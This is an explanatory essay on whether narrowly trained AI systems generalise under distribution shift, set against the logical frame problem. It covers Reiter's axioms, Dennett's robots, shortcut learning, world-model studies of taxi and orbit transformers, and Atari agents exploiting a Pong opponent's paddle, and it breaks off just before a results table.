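# Do AI systems trained on narrow tasks generalise to new situations, and is the frame problem a fair test?

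## What is the frame problem, and what does it mean to generalise?

In machine learning, a system generalises if it does well on cases that were not in its training data. A spam filter, for example, generalises if it catches junk mail that it was not trained on. The frame problem comes from an older branch of artificial intelligence, whose researchers tried to build reasoning machines out of logical sentences. In its original form, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, it is the notational problem of stating what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. Philosophers later applied the name to the wider problem of explaining how an agent, human or machine, picks out the few facts that matter to its actions from the enormous number that do not.

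Generalisation and the frame problem both concern what a machine does in situations its makers did not foresee. Researchers measure generalisation with tests, whereas the frame problem has mostly been debated.

### Training and testing

Suppose a program learns to play a single, simple video game in which a figure runs from left to right, jumps over gaps and earns a point for every coin it picks up. The program is a neural network, a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers. It takes the pixels on the screen as input and outputs a choice of button. Training adjusts those numbers until the choices get better.

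In reinforcement learning the adjustment comes from trial and error. At first the program presses buttons more or less at random, and the figure falls into the first gap. Occasionally a jump lands on a coin. The training procedure then alters the numbers so that the actions leading up to the reward become more likely in similar circumstances, and it may repeat this over millions of attempts. Nobody tells the program what a gap is or writes a rule about jumping before one. The reward marks a run of button presses as good but doesn't identify which features of the screen made them good.

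Other systems learn from examples labelled with the right answer. A program could learn the same game from recordings of a skilled player, by predicting which button the player pressed next. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, start in a similar way, by learning to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data. If the game program has learned on daytime levels, its makers might fine-tune it on night levels, starting from the numbers it already has instead of random ones. Narrow training means training on one task or one small family of tasks. Training the game program from scratch on its one game is narrow training, and so is fine-tuning a broadly trained language model only on tax questions.

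A program may score well on its practice levels by memorising a sequence of button presses for each one, so experimenters test it on levels they held back from training. Suppose a level generator places the coins at random and makes each gap between one and three tiles wide. The experimenters train the program on 500 of these levels and test it on another 100. The test levels are new to the program but in-distribution, because the same process produced them. If the experimenters make the gaps five tiles wide, repaint the scenery or halve the gravity, the new levels are out-of-distribution, because a different process produced them. Such a change between training and use is called a distribution shift.

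The training levels come from a process P, and the levels met in use come from a process Q. The 100 held-back levels are a random sample from P, so the program's average score on them is a fair estimate of how it will do on further levels from P. Because they are not a sample from Q, even a high score on them gives no comparable estimate for levels from Q. Anyone who expects the program to do well on those levels needs some other reason.

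Whether a case is out-of-distribution depends on the process that generated it, not on how strange it looks. An unusual game level with six gaps in a row is in-distribution if the original generator can produce it, while a level that looks ordinary to a person may be out-of-distribution because its generator uses slightly different physics. With a game, anyone can inspect the generator to find out which levels are in-distribution. Nobody can write down the process that generates traffic or the text of the internet, so classifying those cases is partly a judgement.

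A zero-shot test gives a system a new task or variant with no further training and no worked examples. Transfer is better performance on one task because of training on another, and measuring it requires a comparison. Suppose the experimenters train the coin-game program on a second game and train a fresh program on that second game alone. If the coin-game program reaches a given score after one million frames of play and the fresh program takes four million, some of the earlier training has transferred. This can happen even if the coin-game program scored nothing on its zero-shot attempt at the second game. Earlier training can also slow down learning on the new game.

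Much confusion about whether a system "generalises" comes from lumping together three degrees of novelty:

- *New cases of the same kind.* The program plays level 501 from the same generator. The rules, the look and the goal are as before, and only the arrangement is new.
- *A changed version of the task.* The game is recognisably the same, but something that stayed fixed throughout training has moved: the colours, the gravity, the width of the gaps, the speed of the figure.
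- *A different task.* The program faces another game, with other objects and another way of scoring, or something that is not a game at all.

The line between a changed version of a task and a different task is blurry. If coins in a game now lose the player points, the game looks the same on screen, but an agent trained on the old reward has learned to do the opposite of what it should. The distinction is still clear enough to show what a result covers. Success on new levels from the generator used in training is evidence about other levels from that generator, but a claim about altered gravity or a new game needs a separate test.

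### The logical frame problem

The researchers who identified the frame problem wanted to give a machine its knowledge as sentences of formal logic, rather than train it, and let it deduce what would follow from each action it could take. McCarthy's notation for this, the situation calculus, describes a world that changes only when someone performs a named action. McCarthy and Hayes ran into trouble when they tried to prove that a person who looks up a number in the phone book and dials it will get into a conversation. They had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

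The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a simpler example, with one rule for painting an object and one for moving it:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its location follows from the rules. The painting rule makes A blue immediately after it is painted, and the moving rule puts A in the garden immediately after it is moved. Neither rule determines A's colour after the move. A conclusion can be deduced only if it is true in every world that fits the premises, and both rules fit a world in which moving an object to the garden turns it green.

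Frame axioms exclude such worlds by stating what each action does not do:

- If x has colour c, it still has that colour after Move(x, p).
- If x is at position p, it is still there after Paint(x, c).

Now the deduction goes through. A is blue after the painting, moving preserves colour, and so A is blue in the garden.

A realistic world needs a great many of these axioms. Each pairing of an action with a property it doesn't change needs its own axiom, and most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M times N axioms. For example, 100 actions and 200 properties make 20,000 pairings. If each action changes two properties on average, 200 pairings drop out, which leaves 19,800 axioms to write, and each new action requires up to 200 more. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the number at about twice the product of actions and properties,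 because a property that can be true or false needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. They point out that opening a door, using the phone and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada all leave an object's colour unchanged. This method needs a separate axiom for each of those facts.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), considered an obvious shortcut, a blanket rule that anything blue stays blue. The rule fails because it is false: someone can paint a blue thing red, and the machine has to be able to reason about that too.

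### The law of inertia and Reiter's solution

People seem to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common-sense law of inertia, and the logical frame problem amounts to formalising it. This is hard in classical logic because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. A default conclusion has to be withdrawn when an exception turns up, and nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone may move an object into a pot of paint, in which case we should no longer conclude that its colour is unchanged.

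One response was to invent non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, roughly assumes as few abnormal events as the known facts allow. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how this can go wrong with an example known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits and fires it at a victim. We expect the gun to stay loaded and the victim to die. But circumscription equally allows the gun to unload itself during the wait and the victim to live, because that outcome involves no more abnormal events than the expected one.

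A cruder method, from a planning system called STRIPS, keeps a list of everything that is true and gives each action a list of facts to add and facts to delete. All other facts stay on the list. This avoids frame axioms, but Lespérance observes in *Reasoning about Action and the Frame Problem* that the method fails when the machine has incomplete information about the world.

In 1991 Ray Reiter, a logician at the University of Toronto, published a solution that stays within classical logic. It organises the rules by property instead of by action. Write s for a situation and do(a, s) for the situation that results from performing action a in s. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, derives the rule for colour in three steps:

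1. Rewrite the painting rule so that it applies to an arbitrary action a. If a is the action paint(x, c), then the colour of x in do(a, s) is c.
2. Assume that painting is the only thing that ever changes a colour. If x had colour c before the action and does not have it afterwards, then a must have been the action of painting x some other colour.
3. Combine the two and simplify.

The result is a successor state axiom:

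> colour(x, do(a, s)) = c if and only if either a = paint(x, c), or [colour(x, s) = c and a ≠ paint(x, d) for every colour d other than c]

In words, x has colour c after an action exactly when the action painted x that colour, or x already had that colour and the action did not paint it a different one. The letter a stands for any action, so this one axiom covers actions involving doors, telephones and elections. For example, a could be the action of moving object A to the garden just after the painting. Moving is not painting, so the part before the "or" is false. The part after it is true, since A was already blue and the move did not paint it another colour. Therefore A is still blue in the garden, and no separate axiom about moving and colour is needed. Position gets an axiom of the same form.

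Reiter's method needs only one such axiom per property, plus one per action stating when that action is possible. For 200 properties and 100 actions, that makes 300 axioms instead of nearly 20,000 (or about 40,000 on the doubled count). Soutchanski leaves out of this count the axioms stating that differently named actions are different. Their number grows with the square of the number of actions, though a computer can generate them mechanically. Brachman and Levesque point out that the length of each axiom depends on how many actions affect its property. Usually few do, so the axioms are usually short.

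The method depends on the assumption in step 2 that only painting changes colour, which is true only if the person who wrote the axioms thought of every way colour can change. If A fades after a year in strong sunlight, the axiom gives a false conclusion until somebody rewrites it. Soutchanski also notes that the method handles only actions that happen one at a time, have a definite outcome, take no time and have no hidden indirect effects. This is why he describes Reiter's approach as solving the frame problem "sometimes".

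Later work has relaxed some of these limits, and researchers now regard the logical frame problem as largely solved; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "more-or-less solved". Lespérance considers the problem of compactly representing what an action doesn't change to be solved when actions have definite outcomes. But he thinks the problem of efficiently computing what stays the same is solved only in restricted cases, and is most likely unsolvable in general.

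Two related problems have been harder to solve. The ramification problem is how to represent and reason about the indirect effects of an action, as when moving one block also moves the block glued to it. The qualification problem is how to conclude that an action will work when nobody can list everything that might prevent it. For example, a car with petrol and a charged battery might still not start because there is a potato in its tailpipe.

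### The relevance problem

Dennett thought the difficulty over notation was part of a much bigger problem, which Hayes had called "the whole pudding". Dennett introduced this bigger problem with a story about three robots.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 plans to pull the wagon out of the room, and does so before the bomb goes off. The bomb, however, is also on the wagon. R1 knew this, but it worked out only the intended result of its action and missed that the bomb would come out with the battery.

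The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. In the same room, R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. Its deductions are sound, but nothing directs them towards the few consequences that matter among the endless number that do not.

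The last model, R2D1, has a method for labelling each implication as relevant or irrelevant to its task. The designers find it sitting outside the room, doing nothing. When they shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications, adding each to a list as it finds them. The bomb goes off again. R2D1 may have labelled every implication correctly, but its error is to examine each one before ignoring it, which takes as much time as R1D1's proofs.

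Dennett says the designers need a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". People seem to do this constantly. Someone making a sandwich at midnight relies on the facts that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives and that the turkey will move with the plate, without going over these or millions of similar facts. Yet they would change their plan at once if they learned that the turkey was poisoned. So the facts they leave unexamined must somehow still be able to affect what they do.

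An agent could hold exactly the right beliefs and still fail to use the relevant one in time. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 perfect information about probabilities: 0.5 that the door opens inward and not outward, 0.999996 that the room contains no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon when the wagon moves. R1D1 needs the last figure, but still has to find it among all the others. Dennett therefore treats the frame problem as separate from the problem of induction, which concerns what justifies beliefs about things not yet observed.

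The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a robot fetching a teacup from a cupboard to explain what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The robot updates only the facts that the action obviously concerns, here the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. This is fast, and most symbolic AI programs do some version of it, but a simple cut-off like this can miss changes. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the robot's record of where the spoon is is now false. The designers can add a rule about spoons, but the next error will involve something else. General rules about relevance are also difficult because what is relevant depends on the task. Taking out the cup matters to a robot making tea because the cup can now be filled, but to a robot cleaning the cupboard because the shelf where it stood is now bare.

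In the best-known short statement of the problem, the philosopher Jerry Fodor called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view. An agent that stops too early fails like R1, and one that does not stop fails like the other two robots. Fodor argued that no boundary drawn in advance could be safe, because any fact might turn out to bear on an action, just as any observation might turn out to bear on a scientific theory. Fast retrieval does not help. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to think of searching for them.

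Fodor also attacked the law of inertia, using a deliberately silly property. He called a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Turning on the refrigerator then changes every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things as they were. Logicians can easily represent fridgeons. Fodor's point was that inertia is a sensible default only for someone who already describes the world in sensible terms, which the law does not supply.

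Not everyone accepts that this is still the frame problem. Hayes replied that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", as Sperber and Wilson (1996) report in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*. Sperber and Wilson themselves object that Fodor takes rational belief to require all the relevant evidence available, a standard nobody meets. A person choosing a dinner for Granny remembers that she loves a restaurant famous for its osso bucco, and buys veal, forgetting that she once said good veal had become impossible to find. The choice still seems reasonable. Dennett likewise grants that intelligent people overlook flaws in their plans that look obvious afterwards, and he asks only that expectations be reliable, not foolproof. On this milder standard, the relevance problem is how an agent finds enough of what matters, soon enough to act on it, without going through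 everything else. The robots in these examples all work from stored sentences, and philosophers disagree about whether the problem also arises for a system that has learned its behaviour.

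## Why can a system that does well in training fail elsewhere?

Learning theory puts a number on how far a held-back score can be trusted for new cases from the same distribution. Take a finished spam filter. Its true error ε is the share of all messages from some process P that it would put in the wrong folder. Nobody can observe ε directly, but an engineer can run the filter on n messages drawn independently from P and count the mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how misleading the count can be:

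> probability that the measured error is off by t or more ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

With 1,000 messages and t = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.013. If the filter gets 2% of the messages wrong, the engineer can be fairly sure that its true error is below 7%.

The error on the training messages is less reliable than the error on held-back cases. If the training procedure chose among K candidate rules, the chance that at least one has a misleading score can be up to K times as large as for a single rule. With a million candidates, 1,000 training messages give no guarantee, while 5,000 keep the chance below 0.003%. A neural network can represent so many rules that this simple count is useless, which is one reason engineers rely on held-back cases.

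All of this assumes that the messages come from the same distribution, P. Suppose spammers notice which messages get through and send only those. The filter now misses all spam, even though it has not changed and its error rate was measured correctly. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold from one distribution to another, so the standard error bound no longer applies.

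### The Ben-David bound

Saying anything about a second distribution Q requires some assumption that connects it to P. The best-known result of this kind comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010). *UDALM* (2021), which applies it to language models, describes it as a sum of three terms. For any rule h in the set H of rules that the system could have learned:

> ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

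- ε_Q(h) is the error of h on cases from Q, the quantity of interest.
- ε_P(h) is its error on cases from P, which a held-back test estimates.
- d(P, Q) measures how different the two distributions look to rules in H. Take any two of these rules and record how often they disagree with each other on cases from P, and how often on cases from Q. Half of d is the largest gap between those two frequencies that any pair of rules produces.
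- λ is the lowest total error, on P and Q added together, that any single rule in H achieves.

The proof is short. Let h* be the rule with that lowest total.

1. Whenever h is wrong on a case from Q, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So ε_Q(h) is at most ε_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on Q.
2. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on P by at most ½ d(P, Q).
3. Whenever they disagree on a case from P, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement on P is at most ε_P(h) + ε_P(h*).

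Adding these up gives the bound, since ε_P(h*) + ε_Q(h*) is λ.

Engineers can estimate d without knowing any right answers for Q, but not λ, which depends on those answers. One way to estimate d, which *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) discusses, is to train a second classifier to predict which distribution a case came from. If it can't do much better than chance, the distributions look alike. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that even a divergence of zero may not be enough. If the right answers in a yes-or-no task all flip while the inputs stay the same, d is zero, but each rule's error rates on P and Q add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

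### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. Suppose a network has to label photographs, half of cows and half of camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. A rule that uses only the animal's shape is right 90% of the time, because some animals are far away or partly hidden. The background rule does better in training, but it can fail when the backgrounds change.

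| | Training | Random backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape rule | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A learner that uses only the more accurate cue will choose the background. Combining the two cues would not improve its accuracy. If the cues err independently, they disagree on 14% of the training pictures, with the background right on 9.5% and the shape right on 4.5%. The learner therefore does best by following the background whenever the cues conflict, which is the same as using the background alone. This choice is correct for the training data, and more pictures from the same source would only reinforce it.

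The Ben-David bound allows for this failure but doesn't help anyone avoid it. The two rules disagree on 14% of the training pictures, 50% of the pictures with random backgrounds and 86% of those with reversed backgrounds. If H contains only these rules, ½ d is therefore 0.36 for random backgrounds and 0.72 for reversed ones. The shape rule has the lower total error, so λ is 0.2. The bound for the background rule is 0.61 with random backgrounds and 0.97 with reversed ones, compared with actual errors of 0.50 and 0.95. The bound for the shape rule is 0.05 higher in both cases, although that rule's actual error never exceeds 0.10. Only the training error term depends on which rule the learner chose, so the bound ranks rules in the same order as training error.

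Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped failures of this sort from many areas under the name "shortcut learning". They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions, such as real use. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes earlier examples, including networks that gave the same object different labels in different surroundings. It also mentions researchers who blamed the usual ways of measuring performance. That diagnosis fits the cow example, where the background rule would score higher on a held-back test with the usual backgrounds. Agents trained on Atari games learn shortcuts too, so the problem is not limited to pictures.

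A later paper, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), separates how well a cue predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, and finds that networks may favour an easy cue over a more accurate one. For example, a network might rely on the background even if shape predicted the answer better in training. Other researchers have deliberately created shortcuts by adding noise to each training picture that reveals its label. Networks trained on these pictures perform very badly on clean ones.

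### Underspecification

Now suppose background and shape each predict the label 95% of the time. Two networks that differ only in their random starting values could learn to use different cues, and both would get 95% on held-back pictures. If the backgrounds were random, the network that uses shape would still get 95%, but the one that uses background would get 50%.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on data held back from training. The paper reports that such models can behave very differently in use, with examples from medical imaging, language processing and other fields. The general problem is older than machine learning, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman had pointed out that the same evidence always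 fits more than one rule.

A network learns a shortcut because the shortcut scores better in training or is easier to learn. With underspecification, several rules score equally well, so the scores give no reason to expect one over another. To find out which rule a network has learned, an engineer must test it on cases where the rules give different answers. Researchers have done this in small artificial worlds, where they know the full correct rule.

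### A model trained on taxi routes

One of these worlds is the street map of Manhattan, which Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They used records of taxi rides to generate routes, written as strings of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. The input never included a map. They trained one model on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 91 million random walks.

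About 99% of the shortest-path model's routes between new pairs of origins and destinations were valid, and 97% were the shortest possible. Nearly every next turn that either model predicted was legal.

However, legal next turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this using a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full.

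They therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, leave the taxi in the same situation, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same onward routes after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10 on this test and the random-walk model scored 0.50. A second test measured whether the models distinguished routes that end in different situations. The shortest-path model detected 20% of the differences and the random-walk model detected nearly all of them.

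The researchers also drew a map from the random-walk model's answers to 6,400 route requests. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's own error rate, it was much closer to the real Manhattan.

Finally, the researchers tested detours. They kept all the streets open but replaced some of each model's turns with other legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With 1% of turns replaced at random, the share of the shortest-path model's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. When the researchers instead replaced 10% of turns with the legal turn the model ranked lowest, only 6% of its routes were valid. The random-walk model did far better, with 74% of its routes still valid when three-quarters of its turns were replaced at random.

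This difference is expected given the training data. A route with a forced wrong turn is no longer a shortest path, so it is out-of-distribution for a model trained on shortest paths. Random walks, by contrast, contain many turns that lead away from the destination.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were very far from recovering the street map, but later evidence contradicts this for the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could read the taxi's current position from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. At intersections held back from this analysis, they could also predict where a legal move would lead in 89% of cases.

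To check that the model uses its internal code for the taxi's position, the researchers replaced that code when the taxi was one move from its destination. They used the code for a different intersection, from which another move would reach the destination. The model chose the move that would have been right at the false position in 93% of 200 cases, and never did so without the replacement.

The random-walk model has a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on it. The codes for thousands of intersections overlap within a small part of the network's activity. If the signal for the true position weakens, the code for another intersection can override it and produce an illegal turn. The signal became much weaker when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of in-distribution cases but 5.4% of cases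 in the map-drawing test. Artificially strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

The original verdict still fits the shortest-path model. Only 12.7% of its intersections met the standard of 90% accuracy, and its activity showed where a move would lead in less than a quarter of cases. It predicts its usual routes almost perfectly without much of a map. The random-walk model has the map but fails in situations that its training almost never included. Counting failed routes would not distinguish these two problems, which have different remedies. The random-walk model might only need some longer journeys in its training data.

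### A model trained on orbits

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately as ellipses, and decades later Isaac Newton found the law of force that explains them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asking whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn that law.

A transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers learned to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, whose positions were recorded at intervals of a week or six months. The transformer's predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it had not seen, with an R², a measure of fit whose maximum is 1, above 0.9999.

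According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

> F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force, supplying the true value at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Applied to five different samples of the network's predictions, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One had the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. When a simple predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

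Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. This suggests that the network had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, which was all that its training rewarded.

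They also gave a short version of the force task to three 2025 language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the results were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and they didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the results are weak evidence about those models and even weaker evidence about later ones.

Some of the orbit model's failure comes from how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that they had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random code. The network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and learned it only roughly. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

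Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the inputs during training and varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's activity almost exactly (R² about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's mechanics because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

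The Keplerian network, which had the long memory, predicted more accurately because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on familiar orbits would therefore pick the Keplerian one, just as the learner in the cow example chose the background. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better in unfamiliar conditions. Their setting is simpler than the original, with one time interval instead of two.

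### What an adaptable agent must have learned

The orbit and taxi models are accurate on data like their training data, even though they haven't learned the correct law or a full map. But Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does well under a wide enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its world. A causal model covers what would happen if somebody intervened, as well as what usually goes together. For example, cows and grass go together in photographs, but changing the colour of the ground would not change which animal is standing on it.

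The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision, and this decision does not change the part of the world that determines its score. Labelling a picture qualifies, but driving a car does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so that adapting is not trivial.
- The shifts are "local interventions", in which someone sets a variable to a new value, or transforms it, without regard to the other variables. The agent has to do well under all such changes to every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of them.
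- The agent receives a description of the shift, but cannot retrain after it.

If the agent's decisions are optimal under every shift, someone who sees only those decisions can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the score, including what causes what and with what probability. This holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely tuned. If the agent falls short of the best possible score by up to δ, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. When δ is small, the error grows in proportion to it.

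An observer can sometimes work out probabilities from another person's decisions. Suppose a drug causes a rash in 80% of the people who take it. On one hospital ward, a share p of the patients have taken the drug, and the others have taken something that rules out a rash. A doctor who knows p, but has not examined anyone, must guess whether a randomly chosen patient has a rash. The chance is 0.8p, so "rash" is the better guess once p exceeds 0.625. An observer who varies p and sees the doctor switch at 0.625 can calculate the drug's probability of causing a rash, 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, without meeting a patient. Richens and Everitt's proof uses the same idea, mixing interventions until the best decision changes.

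Training examples from one distribution generally do not show which of two correlated variables causes the other. The theorem implies that if a shift makes the right decision depend on which variable is the cause, no training method can guarantee good decisions from those examples alone. A guarantee would require data from interventions or further assumptions about the world.

The theorem shows that an agent without a causal model cannot meet the standard, but not that training on many environments will produce such a model. The standard requires coping with every local intervention, which no practical system has to do. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts has learned some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. The theorem also does not cover some changes, such as the appearance of new variables or a change in how cases are selected.

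A sequel moves from new environments to new goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in one fixed environment that pursues goals made up of steps, such as reaching one place and then another. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe all of it and get from any state to any other, and its rules do not change. The agent succeeds at every goal of up to n steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

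> |P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and at most 0.07 when n is 101. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model of its environment.

The proof again works by offering choices. For example, a robot might face a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. It can achieve its goal either by pressing a left-hand button and then having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or by pressing a right-hand button and then having the door open more than k times. A competent robot presses the right-hand button when k is small and the left-hand one when k is large, switching at around 70. Someone who varies k and watches which button the robot presses first can therefore estimate how often the door opens.

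This finding does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues construct one that makes optimal choices whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could infer those probabilities from its behaviour. They also find that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other, but it may need to know this once someone intervenes on one of them.

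Real agents fail completely at some goals, which would make the bound meaningless. The trained agents did so in an experiment with 20 states and five actions, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model as long as average performance was good. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe.

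In these theorems, an agent "contains" a model if an outsider could work out the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. An accurate model also does not guarantee good behaviour. The taxi model had an accurate map but still lost track of its location.

Agents outside the laboratory are also seldom told what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to infer it from experience. Suppose two cities have a junction that looks identical, but the correct turn is right in one city and left in the other. An agent can't tell the cities apart by what it sees at the junction, so to do nearly as well as possible in both, it must remember something from earlier in the journey that distinguishes them.

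## Do agents trained on one game cope when the game changes?

Video games provide some of the clearest evidence on narrow training, because experimenters control everything the program sees and can change one thing at a time. Much of this research uses games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. In 2015 a program called DQN learned to play many of them from the pixels on the screen, and later programs outscored people on all the games in the standard collection. But researchers usually test a program only on the game it trained on, so its score doesn't show whether it could cope with a small change to that game.

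Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on easier versions of the games they had trained on, without further training (zero-shot). Most of the agents had trained on a single game for 200 million frames, which is over 900 hours of play at normal speed.

### Making the games easier

The code of Atari games is proprietary, so the researchers could not rewrite it. Instead, they overwrote numbers in the console's memory between frames. These numbers record the state of the game, such as where each object is and how fast it is moving, so anyone who knows which number controls what can change the game this way.

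In Pong, for example, the agent and a computer opponent hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The researchers wanted the opponent's paddle to freeze after each of its shots until the agent had returned the ball. They found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is moving towards the agent. Whenever the speed is positive, their program replaces the vertical position of the opponent's paddle with its previous value. The rest of the game runs as usual.

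Other variants stop the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, or remove the monkeys and coconuts that endanger a mother kangaroo on the way to her joey. Some only change colours. The first version of this collection, *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variants of 16 games. By 2025 it had more than 224, of which Blüml and colleagues tested 32, spread over 17 games. (Their text gives the number as 30 in one place, but their results table lists 32.)

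Earlier studies had often made games harder, so a lower score could mean either that the agent had learned the wrong thing or only that the new game was too difficult. Stopping the cars in Freeway rules out the second explanation, because a player who has learned to dodge moving cars should easily avoid stopped ones. To check that the variants were easier, the researchers also had people play 15 of them.

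### The shortcut in Pong

The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The paddle therefore stays close to the height of the ball, so an agent can work out where the ball is from the paddle alone. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier experiments showing that agents rely on this cue and play worse when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently.

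The shortcut is hard to find by inspecting the agent. A common method is to draw an importance map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice. In Pong, the map highlights the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent were tracking the ball. Freezing the opponent's paddle helps show whether the agent relies on that paddle or on the ball.

A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and an agent's final score is its points minus its opponent's. On the original game, four of the six agents that learned from pixels scored between 18 and 20. When the opponent froze between shots, their scores fell to between −15 and −18, not far above the −21 of an agent that presses buttons at random. A fifth agent fell from 5 to −13. The sixth, IMPALA, started lower than the top four, at 9, but fell only to 6, so it depended much less on the opponent's movement.

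### How the agents and the people scored

The table gives scores on the original game and then on the variant. PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning method. IMPALA was the most robust of the six pixel-based agents.

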